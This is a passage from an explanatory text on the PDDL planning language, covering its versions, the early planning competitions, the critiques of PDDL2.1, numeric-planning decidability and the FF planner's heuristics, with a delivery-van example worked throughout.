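    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (road ?x ?y))
    :effect (and (not (van-at ?v ?x)) (van-at ?v ?y)))
  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (parcel-at ?p ?x))
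    :effect (and (not (parcel-at ?p ?x)) (in ?p ?v)))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (in ?p ?v))
    :effect (and (not (in ?p ?v)) (parcel-at ?p ?x))))
```

The first line names the domain so that problem files can refer to it. The `:requirements` line lists the parts of PDDL that the domain uses, here STRIPS actions and types, so a planner that doesn't support one of them can reject the file at once. The `:types` line declares three types of object.

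`:predicates` lists the patterns from which all atoms are built. A name that starts with a question mark is a variable, and the word after the dash is its type. `(road ?x ?y - place)` means there may be a road from one place to another. The first section had no atoms for roads because its map was fixed, but this file has to work for any map.

Each `:action` is a schema whose `:parameters` are the variables to fill in. Its `:precondition` joins the required atoms with `and`. In the `:effect`, an atom inside `not` is a delete effect and any other atom is an add effect, so PDDL has no separate delete list. As in STRIPS, anything the effect doesn't mention stays as it was.

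The problem file describes one particular delivery:

```
(define (problem fetch-parcel)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects a b c - place
            van1 - van
            parcel1 - parcel)
  (:init (road a b) (road b a)
         (road b c) (road c b)
         (van-at van1 a)
         (parcel-at parcel1 c))
  (:goal (parcel-at parcel1 a)))
```

After the problem's name, the `:domain` line gives the domain the problem belongs to, and `:objects` lists the things that exist and their types. The `:init` section gives the initial state. Each road appears twice because a road from A to B doesn't imply one from B to A. The `:goal` refers only to the parcel.

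The five objects allow 16 atoms: nine for roads, three for the van's position, three for the parcel's position and one for the parcel being in the van. The file lists six. Under the closed-world assumption, the other ten are false, so the parcel isn't in the van and no road joins A and C. Without this assumption, each of the ten could be true or false, and the planner would have to allow for 1,024 possible initial states. PDDL has an `:open-world` flag for domains that need to drop the assumption.

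The assumption makes problem files short, but it also means that any fact the author leaves out by mistake is treated as false. If the author forgets `(road c b)`, the van can reach C but never leave. The file is still correct PDDL, and the planner correctly reports that the task has no solution.

Errors in the notation are easier to catch, though they are also easy to make. The first example in the PDDL manual, Pednault's briefcase, declares the predicate `in` with two arguments but uses it with one throughout. The problem description also contains `(place home)`, although the domain has no type or predicate called `place`. Along with the language, the committee distributed a syntax checker designed to find mistakes such as a wrong number of arguments.

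### From three schemas to ten actions

Most planners begin by grounding the task, which means replacing the variables in each schema with every suitable combination of objects. The delivery task has five objects and each schema has three variables, so a planner that ignores types can fill in each schema in 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways.

| Schema | Ignoring types | With types | With types and roads |
|---|---|---|---|
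| drive | 125 | 9 | 4 |
| load | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| unload | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 375 | 15 | 10 |

The types rule out actions such as driving a parcel. Of the nine remaining drives, three go from a place to itself and two go between A and C, where there is no road. No action changes a road, so the planner can delete these five drives. It can then drop the nine road atoms, which leaves the ten actions and seven atoms of the first section.

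The number of concrete actions grows much faster than the size of the PDDL files. With 20 places, five vans and 50 parcels, there are 5,000 load actions and 5,000 unload actions, and each could be useful in some plan. All five planners in the 1998 competition grounded their tasks before searching. They were reliable only up to about 10,000 concrete actions, and none solved a problem with more than 60,000.

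### Physics without advice

Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. Most planners of the time also needed what the committee called advice, such as hints about which action to use for which goal. The committee left advice out of PDDL and admitted that this gave the notation an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". They expected that almost every planner would need to extend the language in its own way.

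They did propose a common way to attach advice, so that other planners could ignore it. For the briefcase, an author could mark "the object is now at the new place" as the main effect of a trip, and "it is no longer at the old place" as a side effect. A planner that used these marks would carry the briefcase somewhere to bring an object there, but never just to get the object out of the house.

Omitting advice made the problem files usable by everyone, but it also left out information that can make planning much faster. A courier knows that there is usually no point in unloading a parcel before its destination. The delivery files don't include this, so a planner has to discover it or waste time on the alternatives. The second competition, in 2000, had a separate track for planners with hand-written knowledge about each domain. The winner, TALplanner from Linköping University in Sweden, used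 such knowledge to discard unpromising sequences of actions. Bacchus, who organised the competition, found it by far the fastest planner there, but thought it unfair to compare it directly with the fully automatic ones. The search rules that Drexler and colleagues had a language model write in 2026 are advice of the same kind.

PDDL's neutrality also had a benefit. A fully automatic planner had to derive its own guidance from the physics of the domain, and a method for doing this could be used in every domain. FF, which won the automatic track in 2000, worked this way.

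Hierarchical planning gained little from the new language. Hierarchical planners break large tasks, such as "deliver the parcel", into smaller ones by following recipes in the model. The 1998 manual has a long section on these recipes, and the competition offered a track for hierarchical planners, but nobody entered. Two decades later, these planners still had no common language, and *HDDL* (2019) proposed one.

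### Five planners in Pittsburgh

Nine or ten teams had said they would enter the STRIPS track, but only four took part: Blackbox, HSP, IPP and STAN. IPP also competed in the ADL track, against SGP. Every planner except HSP used techniques from Graphplan, an influential planner of the mid-1990s.

In the first round, the teams had two or three days to run their planners and could adjust them as they went. The second round allowed no more adjustments. The STRIPS problems came from six domains:

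- Movie, about preparing to watch a film, which was easy for every planner.
- Gripper, in which a robot with two hands carries balls between two rooms.
- Logistics, in which trucks and aircraft deliver packages.
- Mystery, a transport domain with limited fuel.
- Mprime, a version of Mystery in which fuel can move between places.
- Grid, used only in the second round, in which a robot needs keys to enter some squares.

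*The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, a web page kept by ICAPS, the conference series that succeeded AIPS, preserves the organisers' report. In the ADL track, IPP solved 69 problems and SGP 38, so the committee declared IPP the winner. The STRIPS results were harder to interpret.

| Planner | Round 1: solved (of 140) | Average time (s) | Score | Round 2: solved (of 15) | Average time (s) | Score |
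|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox | 63 | 1.5 | 163.8 | 8 | 2.5 | 172.3 |
| HSP | 82 | 35.5 | 233.6 | 9 | 25.9 | 119.9 |
| IPP | 63 | 7.4 | 158.8 | 11 | 17.4 | 271.3 |
| STAN | 64 | 55.4 | 177.6 | 7 | 1.3 | 180.6 |

The score combined the length of the plans with the time taken to find them, and gave extra credit for quickly solving problems that other planners could not solve. In the second round, HSP solved more problems than STAN or Blackbox but got the lowest score. The committee thought the formula gave counterintuitive results and declined to name a winner of the STRIPS track. They concluded in their report that it is hard to learn anything from the figures, except that all the planners did very well by the standards of a few years earlier. Many plans had 30 or 40 actions, and some had more than 100.

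The numbers of solved problems are also hard to compare. Thirty of the 140 first-round problems came from Movie, and they account for almost half of what Blackbox, IPP and STAN solved. Most of HSP's lead came from Gripper, where it solved all 20 problems and each of the other planners solved at most five. HSP did this by carrying one ball at a time, although the robot has two hands. The other planners failed because they searched through the many equivalent orders in which the robot can carry the balls. The size of the problems wasn't the cause, since even the largest Gripper problem has only 340 concrete actions.

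Fifty-two of the problems went unsolved, but at least 11 of these, all in the Mystery domain, had no solution. Some of the planners proved this and got no credit for it. Blackbox and STAN looked for plans with the fewest time steps, where several vehicles can act in the same step, while the judges counted individual actions. HSP did not try to find the shortest plan. On one Logistics problem, it was the only planner to find a plan, which had 112 actions. STAN's developers later found one with 37.

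The entrants were supposed to be domain-independent, but IPP's team manually switched on one of its components for Gripper. This component removes objects that seem irrelevant, and it removed one of the robot's hands. The first round's rules allowed this, but it meant that a person rather than the program had recognised the kind of domain.

### A smaller language for 2000

The 1998 manual defines 20 requirement flags. Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, kept three: `:strips`, `:adl` and `:typing`. ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, an annotated list of the language's versions, gives the reason for the cuts: nobody had used the other features in the competition. The main losses were:

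- Axioms, which derive some atoms from others. In Blocks World, an axiom can define "above" in terms of "on", so that actions need to update only "on".
- Safety constraints, conditions that a plan must not leave newly violated at its end. The manual's example is a program that may not delete files unless there is a copy on tape.
- Hierarchical actions, the recipes for large tasks.
- Numerical fluents, quantities that actions can change, such as the amount of water in a jug.

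Bacchus also removed negative preconditions from STRIPS actions, so a model without ADL needs extra atoms such as "yard free". All later versions of PDDL build on this subset, and some of them brought back axioms and numbers, which no entrant had supported by the summer of 1998.

The shorter definition was still ambiguous. Bacchus defines the result of an action as the old state with the add effects added and the delete effects removed, but doesn't specify which happens first. The order matters if someone adds a road from A to A, because driving along it both deletes and adds "van at A". If the deletion comes first, as in the formula in the first section, the van stays at A, but if the addition comes first, the van ends up with no location.

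### What the benchmarks rewarded

The second competition attracted 15 teams, three times as many as the first. Bacchus (2001) reports in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* that the planners were orders of magnitude faster than those of two years before. ICAPS still offers all the domains, problems, plans and running times for download, so anyone can compare a new planner with the ones that competed.

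New search methods made planners faster, and these methods did not come from PDDL. But common tests helped correct a mistaken belief about which methods were worth pursuing. For most of the field's history, Bacchus recalls, researchers had dismissed forward search as impractical. A forward planner starts in the initial state and applies actions until it reaches the goal. HSP, a forward planner, solved the most problems in the first round in 1998, and forward planners won both tracks in 2000. These results would have been much easier to explain away if each team had chosen its own problems.

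Rintanen (2015) makes the main case against PDDL in *Impact of Modeling Languages on the Theory and Practice in Planning Research*. Rintanen agrees that the language was useful at first, but argues that it then drew researchers towards problems that the language itself had created. For example, most PDDL models consist entirely of true-or-false atoms. The van's position takes three atoms, of which exactly one is true at any time, but the files have no way to state this directly. With one variable for the van (A, B or C) and one for the parcel (A, B, C or in the van), the only possible combinations would be the 12 states that the van can reach, without the 116 nonsensical ones.

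Many modern planners need these variables, so they first analyse the atoms to recover them. Rintanen points out that this can take several minutes even on small problems, and that a line of research exists largely to recover information the model's author already had. Numbers are also awkward to represent as atoms. If a fuel gauge with levels from 0 to 10 is represented this way, each drive needs ten versions, one for every level from which the van can set off. A planner that searches backwards from the goal then has to guess how much fuel will be left at the end.

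*Modeling and Computation in Planning* (Francès and Geffner, 2015) provides some experimental support. Francès and Geffner used a richer language whose variables can have many values, and obtained better heuristics and plans. They chose test examples to illustrate the point, so the results show that a richer language can help, but not how often it would.

It is less clear that the language itself is to blame. PDDL had numbers in 1998, but few planners supported them and the competition didn't test them. A 2008 version added variables with many values, yet seven years later Rintanen found that almost all the competition problems still encoded such variables as atoms. This suggests that the benchmarks have had more influence than the syntax. According to Rintanen, the vast majority of papers on classical planning test their ideas only on competition problems. He gives no count, but if he is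 right, authors have little reason to support a feature that those problems don't use.

Almost all the benchmarks also involve several vehicles or machines that could work at the same time, but classical planning measures a plan by the total cost of its actions. By this measure, two vans delivering in parallel are no better than one van doing all the work, even if the customers get their parcels in half the time.

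Competitors also receive every model ready-made, so a team can win without describing a domain. The competition therefore gave planning researchers a strong incentive to make search faster but almost none to make models easier to write.

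## PDDL2.1 and after: adding time, numbers and preferences

Maria Fox and Derek Long, who organised the third planning competition in 2002, wanted planners there to handle time, fuel and other quantities. Some research groups already had planners that did, but each group used its own notation, which made the results hard to reproduce. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes the extended language they designed for the competition. They kept existing PDDL files valid and divided the language into levels.

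| Level | What it adds | Used in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (the true-or-false core of PDDL) | Yes |
| 2 | Numbers | Yes |
| 3 | Actions that take time, with effects at their start and end | Yes |
| 4 | Effects that continue throughout an action | No |
| 5 | Processes and events outside the agent's direct control | No |

Fox and Long left levels 4 and 5 out of the competition because planners couldn't handle them yet.

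### The delivery van with a clock and a fuel tank

A numeric fluent is a number attached to one or more objects, such as the fuel in a van or the driving time between two places. A durative action is an action that takes time, and each of its conditions and effects has a label for when it applies. With both features, the drive action of the delivery example becomes:

```
(:functions (fuel ?v - van)
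            (fuel-needed ?x ?y - place)
            (drive-time ?x ?y - place))

(:durative-action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?x ?y - place)
  :duration (= ?duration (drive-time ?x ?y))
  :condition (and (at start (van-at ?v ?x))
                  (at start (>= (fuel ?v) (fuel-needed ?x ?y)))
                  (over all (road ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (van-at ?v ?x)))
               (at start (decrease (fuel ?v) (fuel-needed ?x ?y)))
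               (at end (van-at ?v ?y))))
```

| | At the start | Throughout | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Van at x, enough fuel | Road from x to y exists | None |
| Effects | Van no longer at x, fuel goes down | None | Van at y |

During the drive the van has no location, so nobody can load a parcel into it. The model subtracts all the fuel for the drive at the start, although a real van burns it gradually. Fox and Long recommend this because it stops another action from using fuel the drive will need. For the same reason, a refuelling action should add fuel only when it ends.

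Suppose each drive takes 40 minutes and uses 3 litres, loading and unloading take 5 minutes each, and the van starts with 15 litres. Loading also has the condition `(over all (van-at ?v ?x))`. The six-step plan below uses 12 litres.

| Start (minutes) | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | drive from A to B | 40 |
| 40.001 | drive from B to C | 40 |
| 80.002 | load at C | 5 |
| 85.002 | drive from C to B | 40 |
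| 125.003 | drive from B to A | 40 |
| 165.004 | unload at A | 5 |

The tiny gaps come from a rule that Fox and Long call "no moving targets", which forbids two actions from using the same fact or number at the same instant if one of them is changing it. The first drive makes "van at B" true at minute 40, so the second drive, which needs this fact, has to start slightly later. The van can leave C the moment loading ends, because an "over all" condition covers only the time between the two end points. Without that condition, the van could set off at 80.003, and the parcel would appear in it five minutes later, when the van was already on the road.

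Some tasks can be solved only by overlapping actions. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a coin lies in a dark basement, and the agent has a match. The action of striking the match lights the basement when it starts and leaves it dark when it ends, so the agent must pick up the coin while the match is burning.

The problem file can also include a metric, a formula for judging plans. With `(:metric minimize (total-time))`, the best plan is the one that delivers fastest. Another formula could give one vehicle's fuel use double weight. With a poorly chosen metric, there may be no best plan. For example, if plans score higher for leaving more fuel in the tank and nothing limits refuelling, each extra refuelling improves the plan. Quite a few planners in 2002 ignored the metric while searching and only used it to score the plan they found.

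### Is an action with a duration the right unit?

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2003 with five invited commentaries. In *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2006), Fox and Long replied to four of the commentaries and presented PDDL+, which developed the ideas of level 5.

McDermott (2003), in *PDDL2.1 – The Art of the Possible?*, objected that PDDL2.1 uses durative actions both for things that take a fixed time, such as a flight from New York to London, and for things that continue until somebody stops them, such as water boiling on the heat. PDDL2.1 treats both as something the agent is doing, so it can't express that the water keeps boiling if the cook gets locked out of the kitchen. McDermott wanted processes, which run whenever their conditions are true, whatever the agent does.

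Fox and Long agreed with him. On the competition committee, all three had argued for processes, but the majority thought they were too big a step. PDDL+ replaced the continuous actions of level 4 with processes and kept fixed-length actions for activities whose inner workings don't matter to the plan.

*The Case for Durative Actions* (Smith, 2003) argues for richer actions than PDDL2.1 allows. Its example is a spacecraft that turns to point an instrument. The thrusters fire briefly, the craft coasts for several minutes, and the thrusters fire again to stop it. The craft vibrates and its controller is busy only during the firings, but PDDL2.1 allows effects only at the start and end of an action. A simple model therefore has to block the controller for the whole turn. Splitting the turn into parts takes four actions, plus artificial atoms that keep them in order. It also implies that the planner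 can choose the parts separately, although the spacecraft may accept only a single "turn" command.

Smith proposed allowing conditions and effects at any point during an action. Fox and Long had rejected this in 2003 because it complicates the language without letting it express anything new. In 2006 they accepted that the actions in PDDL2.1 were restrictive, and suggested building richer ones on top of PDDL+, much as programmers build high-level languages on top of machine code. Their reply addresses what the language can express, but Smith was complaining about the work of writing and solving such models.

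Bacchus thought PDDL2.1 already had too many features. His planner TLPlan had no "over all" or "at end" conditions, yet his team had encoded every domain of the 2002 competition for it. In *The Power of Modeling*, Bacchus (2003) suggests that the loading action should add an atom "loading" and delete it at the end, and that the driving action should require this atom to be false. The current state then contains everything needed to decide whether an action is possible.

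Without "over all" conditions, adding a new activity can mean revising the old actions. If a modeller adds tyre changes to the delivery model but forgets to mention them in the drive action, the van can leave during a tyre change. With "over all", the tyre change includes the condition that the van stays put. Bacchus proposed defining one atom, "must be stationary", which is true during loading, refuelling or a tyre change, and allowing driving only when it is false. He argued that modellers have to understand how their actions interfere in any case, and that "over all" only hides the problem. But his solution needs axioms, which PDDL2.1 didn't have.

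Another of his proposals was to model an interruptible activity as an action with a default ending, plus a separate action that stops it early. Fox and Long replied that this is similar to PDDL+ but covers only changes that depend on time alone. The proposal can't handle two processes that affect the same quantity, such as two burners under one pan.

### Should the language follow the planners?

PDDL2.1 doesn't allow numbers as arguments of actions. A modeller can write "fly from Paris to Rome" but not "fly at altitude x" for an arbitrary number x. Fox and Long's philosophical reason was that numbers are properties of objects, not objects themselves. Their practical reason was that many planners ground their actions before searching, which is impossible if there are infinitely many altitudes.

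McDermott thought this gave existing planners too much influence. In his view, a language should be designed around real problems, problems just out of reach and clear definitions, with what existing planners could handle coming last. A planner that can't handle a feature could skip the tasks that use it. Fox and Long had explained in 2003 that without a language people could use, there would have been no competitors. With PDDL+, they moved towards McDermott's position and argued that the limits of practical planning are no reason to restrict what a language can express.

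Geffner (2003), in *PDDL 2.1: Representation vs. Computation*, worried that if the planning problem kept changing, a small research community would never get good at solving any version of it. He asked whether general planners could yet solve Blocks World well. If they couldn't, he argued, the field might still lack basic ideas that richer problems would need too. He also doubted that any one method could work for every metric, since finding a short plan and finding one that saves fuel may be entirely different computational problems.

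Geffner's most specific criticism was about resources. If seven workers are available and each job needs two, three jobs can run at once. PDDL2.1 has no direct way to declare this, so the modeler has to encode it in the conditions and effects of the actions. Two actions that move different blocks don't interfere with each other in the model, so a plan may schedule them at the same time even if the robot has only one arm. To prevent this, the modeler has to add an atom such as "arm free". Fox and Long's 2006 reply doesn't discuss Geffner's commentary.

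### Does it fit real applications?

Fox and Long presented PDDL2.1 as a bridge to real problems. Boddy (2003), in *Imperfect Match*, pointed out that none of the four applied systems Fox and Long cited was a conventional classical planner. In many applications the hard part is resolving conflicts over resources, which PDDL2.1 describes only indirectly. Its fixed set of objects also rules out tasks such as image processing, where a program creates new files as it runs.

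Boddy also suspected a mathematical error in level 4, where a continuous effect has the form "increase the position by time × velocity". If a vehicle accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared, its velocity after 10 seconds is 20 metres per second. Multiplying that by the time gives 200 metres, twice the true distance. Fox and Long's formal definition avoids this by treating velocity as the position's rate of change and integrating it over time, which gives the correct 100 metres.

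To motivate PDDL+, they used an oil refinery for which Boddy and his colleague Johnson had built a planning system. One of its problems had 14,000 continuous variables, 18,000 constraints and only about 40 yes-or-no decisions. Boddy and Johnson estimated that a coarse model that lost 1 per cent of efficiency could cost a quarter of a million dollars a day. The example is good evidence that some applications need to model continuous change. But a solver written for refineries handled it, so it also supports Boddy's doubt that general planners would be central to such work. The 2006 reply credits him with foreseeing the value of events, but doesn't discuss resources or the creation of objects.

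### What numbers and overlapping actions cost

A classical task has finitely many states, so a planner can in principle search them all to find out whether a plan exists. Adding numeric variables can make the number of states infinite. Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with numbers is undecidable in general, so no program can correctly determine for every such task whether a plan exists.

*Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) outlines why numeric planning is undecidable in general. An abacus program is a list of simple instructions that change the numbers in a few registers or test whether one is zero. Two registers are enough to imitate any Turing machine. A planning task can store each register as a numeric fluent and use atoms to record which instruction comes next. If the goal is to reach the last instruction, a plan exists exactly when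 the program stops, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program stops.

If actions can only add fixed amounts to numbers, planning is decidable with one number but undecidable with three. Gnad and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is also undecidable with two numbers and a single atom. Helal and Lakemeyer showed that it is decidable with two numbers and no atoms. The reachable states can form infinite, evenly spaced rows, and their algorithm searches whole rows at a time. According to *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*, planning with more numbers stays undecidable even if every condition concerns only one of them.

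In practice, this matters most when a task has no solution. Breadth-first search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. The delivery van task avoids this problem because the tank holds a limited number of whole litres and so has only finitely many levels.

When actions can overlap, a planning language has to define what happens if two occur at the same instant. TLPlan allowed this but applied the actions in a fixed order. Fox and Long rejected that approach because no machine can carry out actions both simultaneously and in sequence. They also did not want a plan to depend on perfect timing. For example, a bowl of soup spills if someone lifts only one side. In some logics of action, lifting both sides at exactly the same moment cancels the spill. In PDDL2.1, a modeller would instead represent each lift as a gradual tilt, which spills the soup unless the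 other lift follows soon enough.

### Later versions

The 2004 competition used PDDL2.2, by Stefan Edelkamp and Jörg Hoffmann. It added only two features, because its committee thought PDDL2.1 was still a serious challenge for planners, according to the International Planning Competition's page on the language. Derived predicates brought back the axioms of 1998, so Bacchus's general atom became possible:

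```
(:derived (must-be-stationary ?v - van)
  (or (loading ?v) (refuelling ?v) (changing-tyre ?v)))
```

Timed initial literals describe changes that will happen at known times, such as a shop opening at nine. In the delivery example, `(at 90 (not (road c b)))` closes the road from C to B at minute 90. The van would be on that road from minute 85 to minute 125, so the closure violates the drive action's "over all" condition. If the road reopens at minute 200, the van has to wait at C, and the parcel arrives about 115 minutes late.

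PDDL3.0, used in 2006, was for users who want more than they can get. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced goals that a plan may miss at a price. The dispatcher might like the van to finish at B, but not at any cost:

```
(:goal (and (parcel-at parcel1 a)
            (preference park (van-at van1 b))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-time) (* 30 (is-violated park))))
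```

Driving back to B takes 40 minutes and missing the preference adds a penalty of only 30, so the best plan leaves the van at A. If the penalty were 50, the best plan would be to drive the van back to B.

PDDL3.0 also has constraints on the whole course of a plan. `(at-most-once (van-at van1 b))` would make the delivery impossible, because the van passes through B in both directions. These constraints are easy to get wrong. The online guide Planning.wiki illustrates "visit London before Glasgow" with `(sometime-after (at lorry1 london) (at lorry1 glasgow))`, but this means that any visit to London must be followed by a visit to Glasgow, so a lorry that goes straight to Glasgow and never visits London satisfies it.

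PDDL3.1, from 2008, added object fluents, which are variables whose values are objects. The van's location becomes one variable, and driving changes it with `(assign (location ?v) ?y)`. This replaces the old value, so the author can't forget to delete it. It also removes the need to recover such variables from separate atoms, which Rintanen criticised. The feature had a slow start. The International Planning Competition's *Changes in PDDL 3.1* has a heading for an illustrative example, followed only by a request that someone provide one. The organisers wrote of "a bit of a chicken-and-egg problem" in a mailing-list message, *IPC website update*.

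PDDL+ is for worlds that change by themselves. Fox and Long's main example is based on Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged in sunlight and drained through its instruments and heater. A process describes gradual change, while an event happens as soon as its conditions are true, whether or not the agent wants it to:

```
(:process burn-fuel
  :parameters (?v - van)
  :precondition (on-road ?v)
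  :effect (decrease (fuel ?v) (* #t (burn-rate ?v))))

(:event run-dry
  :parameters (?v - van)
  :precondition (and (on-road ?v) (<= (fuel ?v) 0))
  :effect (and (not (on-road ?v)) (stranded ?v)))
```

The symbol `#t` stands for elapsed time. The plan lists only the agent's actions, so the planner must work out which events they will trigger. Fox and Long identified parts of PDDL+ in which planning remains decidable, but these are narrow. One requires a quantity to be reset whenever its rate of change alters, which rules out opening a second tap while a tank is filling.

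In HDDL, the 2019 language for hierarchical planners, a method is a recipe for a larger task:

```
(:method fetch-by-van
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x ?y - place)
  :task (deliver ?p ?y)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (get-to ?v ?x) (load ?p ?v ?x)
                         (get-to ?v ?y) (unload ?p ?v ?y)))
```

Other methods give the steps for `get-to`. A plan has to be built from the methods, so a sequence of actions that reaches the goal another way doesn't count.

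### What planners accept, and who maintains the language

No planner can be expected to accept all of these features. Many classical planners are based on Fast Downward, which was built for tasks described by true-or-false facts. It supports derived predicates and action costs, but not durations or general numeric fluents. Numeric planning is an active field of its own, although much of the work covers only part of level 2. For example, *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) leaves out durations, allows one number per condition and lets actions add only constants.

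Other researchers are removing restrictions that the planners of 2002 imposed. *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) presents a way to find the applicable actions in each state without grounding every action in advance. *Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search with Delayed Partial Expansions* (2025) describes a method that lets the planner choose numbers as part of an action, such as how many litres to pump. PDDL2.1 had ruled this out. Support for PDDL3.0 is patchier. Planning.wiki rates support for both preferences and constraints "medium" and the use of constraints "low", but these are rough judgements, not based on a count.

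PDDL has no standards body. Competition organisers defined the main versions, and the list on ICAPS's 2008 competition site ends with PDDL3.1. Later additions, such as HDDL, have come from individual research groups. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2023) proposes another, which constrains the actions in a plan instead of the states. The documentation also depends on volunteers. *A PDDL Reference Guide* opens with the heading "Help Wanted" and asks readers to complete a survey on which parts of the language they use.

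## FF and its successors: how one planner finds plans in any domain

A PDDL file doesn't say which actions bring a planner closer to the goal, so a domain-independent planner has to work that out itself. Since 2000, most planners have done this by solving an easier version of the task, in which nothing true ever becomes false, and using the length of that solution as a guide. FF, short for Fast-Forward, made this approach standard. Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel wrote it at the University of Freiburg and won the automatic track of the 2000 planning competition with it.

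### Before FF

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many researchers worked on partial-order planning. A partial-order planner collects actions that achieve the goals and their preconditions, and puts two actions in order only when one would destroy something the other needs. This lets it find the shortest plan for the Sussman anomaly, the three-block task for which STRIPS can't. The planner selects "A onto B" and "B onto C" without deciding which comes first. Putting A onto B would cover B, which must be clear when the arm lifts it, so "B onto C" has to come earlier. C starts on A, which must also be clear, so the planner adds "C to table". Since B would cover C, this move has to come before "B onto C". That leaves only one order, which is the three-move plan. However, an unfinished partial-order plan doesn't correspond to any particular state, which makes it hard to judge how much work remains.

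Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst published in 1995, was much faster. It builds a graph of alternating layers: the atoms true at the start, the actions possible there, the atoms those actions could make true, and so on. It also marks pairs that exclude each other. For example, after one step the van could be at A or at B, but not both. In the delivery task, these marks keep "parcel at A" out of the graph until layer 6, which matches the six actions in the shortest plan. Once a layer contains all the goals and no two of them exclude each other, Graphplan searches backwards through the graph for a plan. If it finds none, it adds another layer.

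Henry Kautz and Bart Selman's planner SATPLAN translates planning problems into logic. For a given number of steps, it writes a formula that has a solution exactly when a plan of that length exists. It then calls a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. A simple encoding of the six-step delivery needs 109 variables: one for each of the seven atoms at seven moments, and one for each of the ten actions at six steps. In 1999, Kautz and Selman predicted that SAT solvers would improve so quickly that research on planning methods would become unnecessary, as Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) recall in *The FF Planning System*.

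Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's planner HSP went back to forward search. It used only the model to estimate the distance to the goal from each state it reached. Drew McDermott had independently built Unpop, a planner based on a similar idea, in 1996.

### A world in which nothing becomes false

HSP's estimate comes from the delete relaxation, a simplified task in which every action keeps its preconditions and add effects but loses its delete effects. In the relaxed task, a van that drives from A to B is at both places afterward.

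The effect is easier to see if the delivery task has a second goal, for the van to end at C. The shortest real plan now has eight actions, the six from before plus two more drives. In the relaxed task, a planner can work out in layers how soon each atom could become true.

| Layer | New atoms | Actions that add them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | van at A, parcel at C | (start) |
| 1 | van at B | drive from A to B |
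| 2 | van at C | drive from B to C |
| 3 | parcel in van | load at C |
| 4 | parcel at A, parcel at B | unload at A, unload at B |

The shortest relaxed plan has four actions: drive to B, drive to C, load at C and unload at A. The van can unload at A without driving back because, in the relaxation, it never stopped being there. For the same reason, it is still at C at the end. The relaxed plan omits all four later drives.

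Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, as Bylander proved, so planners use cheaper estimates. HSP gives each atom a cost. An atom that is already true costs 0, and for any other atom p

cost(p) = 1 + min over actions a that add p of Σ cost(q), for all q in pre(a)

The additive heuristic sums the costs of the goals. Here "parcel at A" costs 4 and "van at C" costs 2, so it gives 6. The maximum heuristic takes the largest cost wherever the additive heuristic takes a sum, including over the goals, and gives 4. A second task shows how the estimates differ. It has three parcels at C that must all go to A, and no goal for the van.

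| | One parcel, van ends at C | Three parcels | Can it exceed the true cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 8 | 10 | – |
| Cheapest relaxed plan | 4 | 8 | No |
| Maximum heuristic | 4 | 4 | No |
| Additive heuristic | 6 | 12 | Yes |

The additive heuristic treats the goals as independent. With three parcels, it counts the trip to C three times, although the van makes it only once.

An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true cost. Every real plan is also a relaxed plan, so the cheapest relaxed plan can't cost more than the cheapest real one. The maximum heuristic never exceeds the cost of the cheapest relaxed plan, so it is admissible too. Admissibility matters for optimal planning because A* guarantees a cheapest plan only with an admissible estimate. If the estimate for a state on the cheapest route is too high, A* may return a more expensive plan before it expands that state.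 A satisficing planner doesn't have to find the cheapest plan, so it can use the additive heuristic, whose larger and more varied estimates often help the search.

### How FF searches

FF looks for a relaxed plan that is reasonably short and quick to find, though not necessarily the shortest. It builds the layers from the current state and then goes through them backwards. For each goal, it selects an action from the layer just before the goal first appears. If several actions would do, it picks the one whose preconditions appeared earliest. Any preconditions that aren't yet true become new goals in the layers where they first appear. One pass is enough because no action in the relaxed task can undo the effects of another.

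In the delivery task, FF selects unloading at A to achieve the goal "parcel at A", then loading at C, which must happen first. Loading requires "van at C", which is also a goal, so FF selects the drive from B to C only once. It then selects the drive from A to B. The relaxed plan has four actions, so FF's estimate is 4. The additive heuristic gives 6 because it counts both drives twice. Since FF's relaxed plan isn't always the shortest, its estimate isn't admissible.

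The relaxed plan also indicates what to do next. FF calls an action helpful if it is possible now and adds something that the relaxed plan needs in layer 1. When the van is at C with the parcel on board, it can drive to B or unload the parcel again. Only the drive is helpful. FF identifies helpful actions from add effects and preconditions alone.

FF searches by enforced hill-climbing. Ordinary hill-climbing moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate and can get stuck when no neighbour has a lower estimate than the current state. FF instead runs a breadth-first search from its current state, using only helpful actions, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It adds the actions leading there to its plan and never backtracks over them.

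| Actions so far | State | FF's estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | van at A, parcel at C | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | van at B, parcel at C | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | van at C, parcel at C | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | van at C, parcel in van | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | van at B, parcel in van | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | van at A, parcel in van | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | van at A, parcel at A | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | van at B, parcel at A | 1 | 1 |
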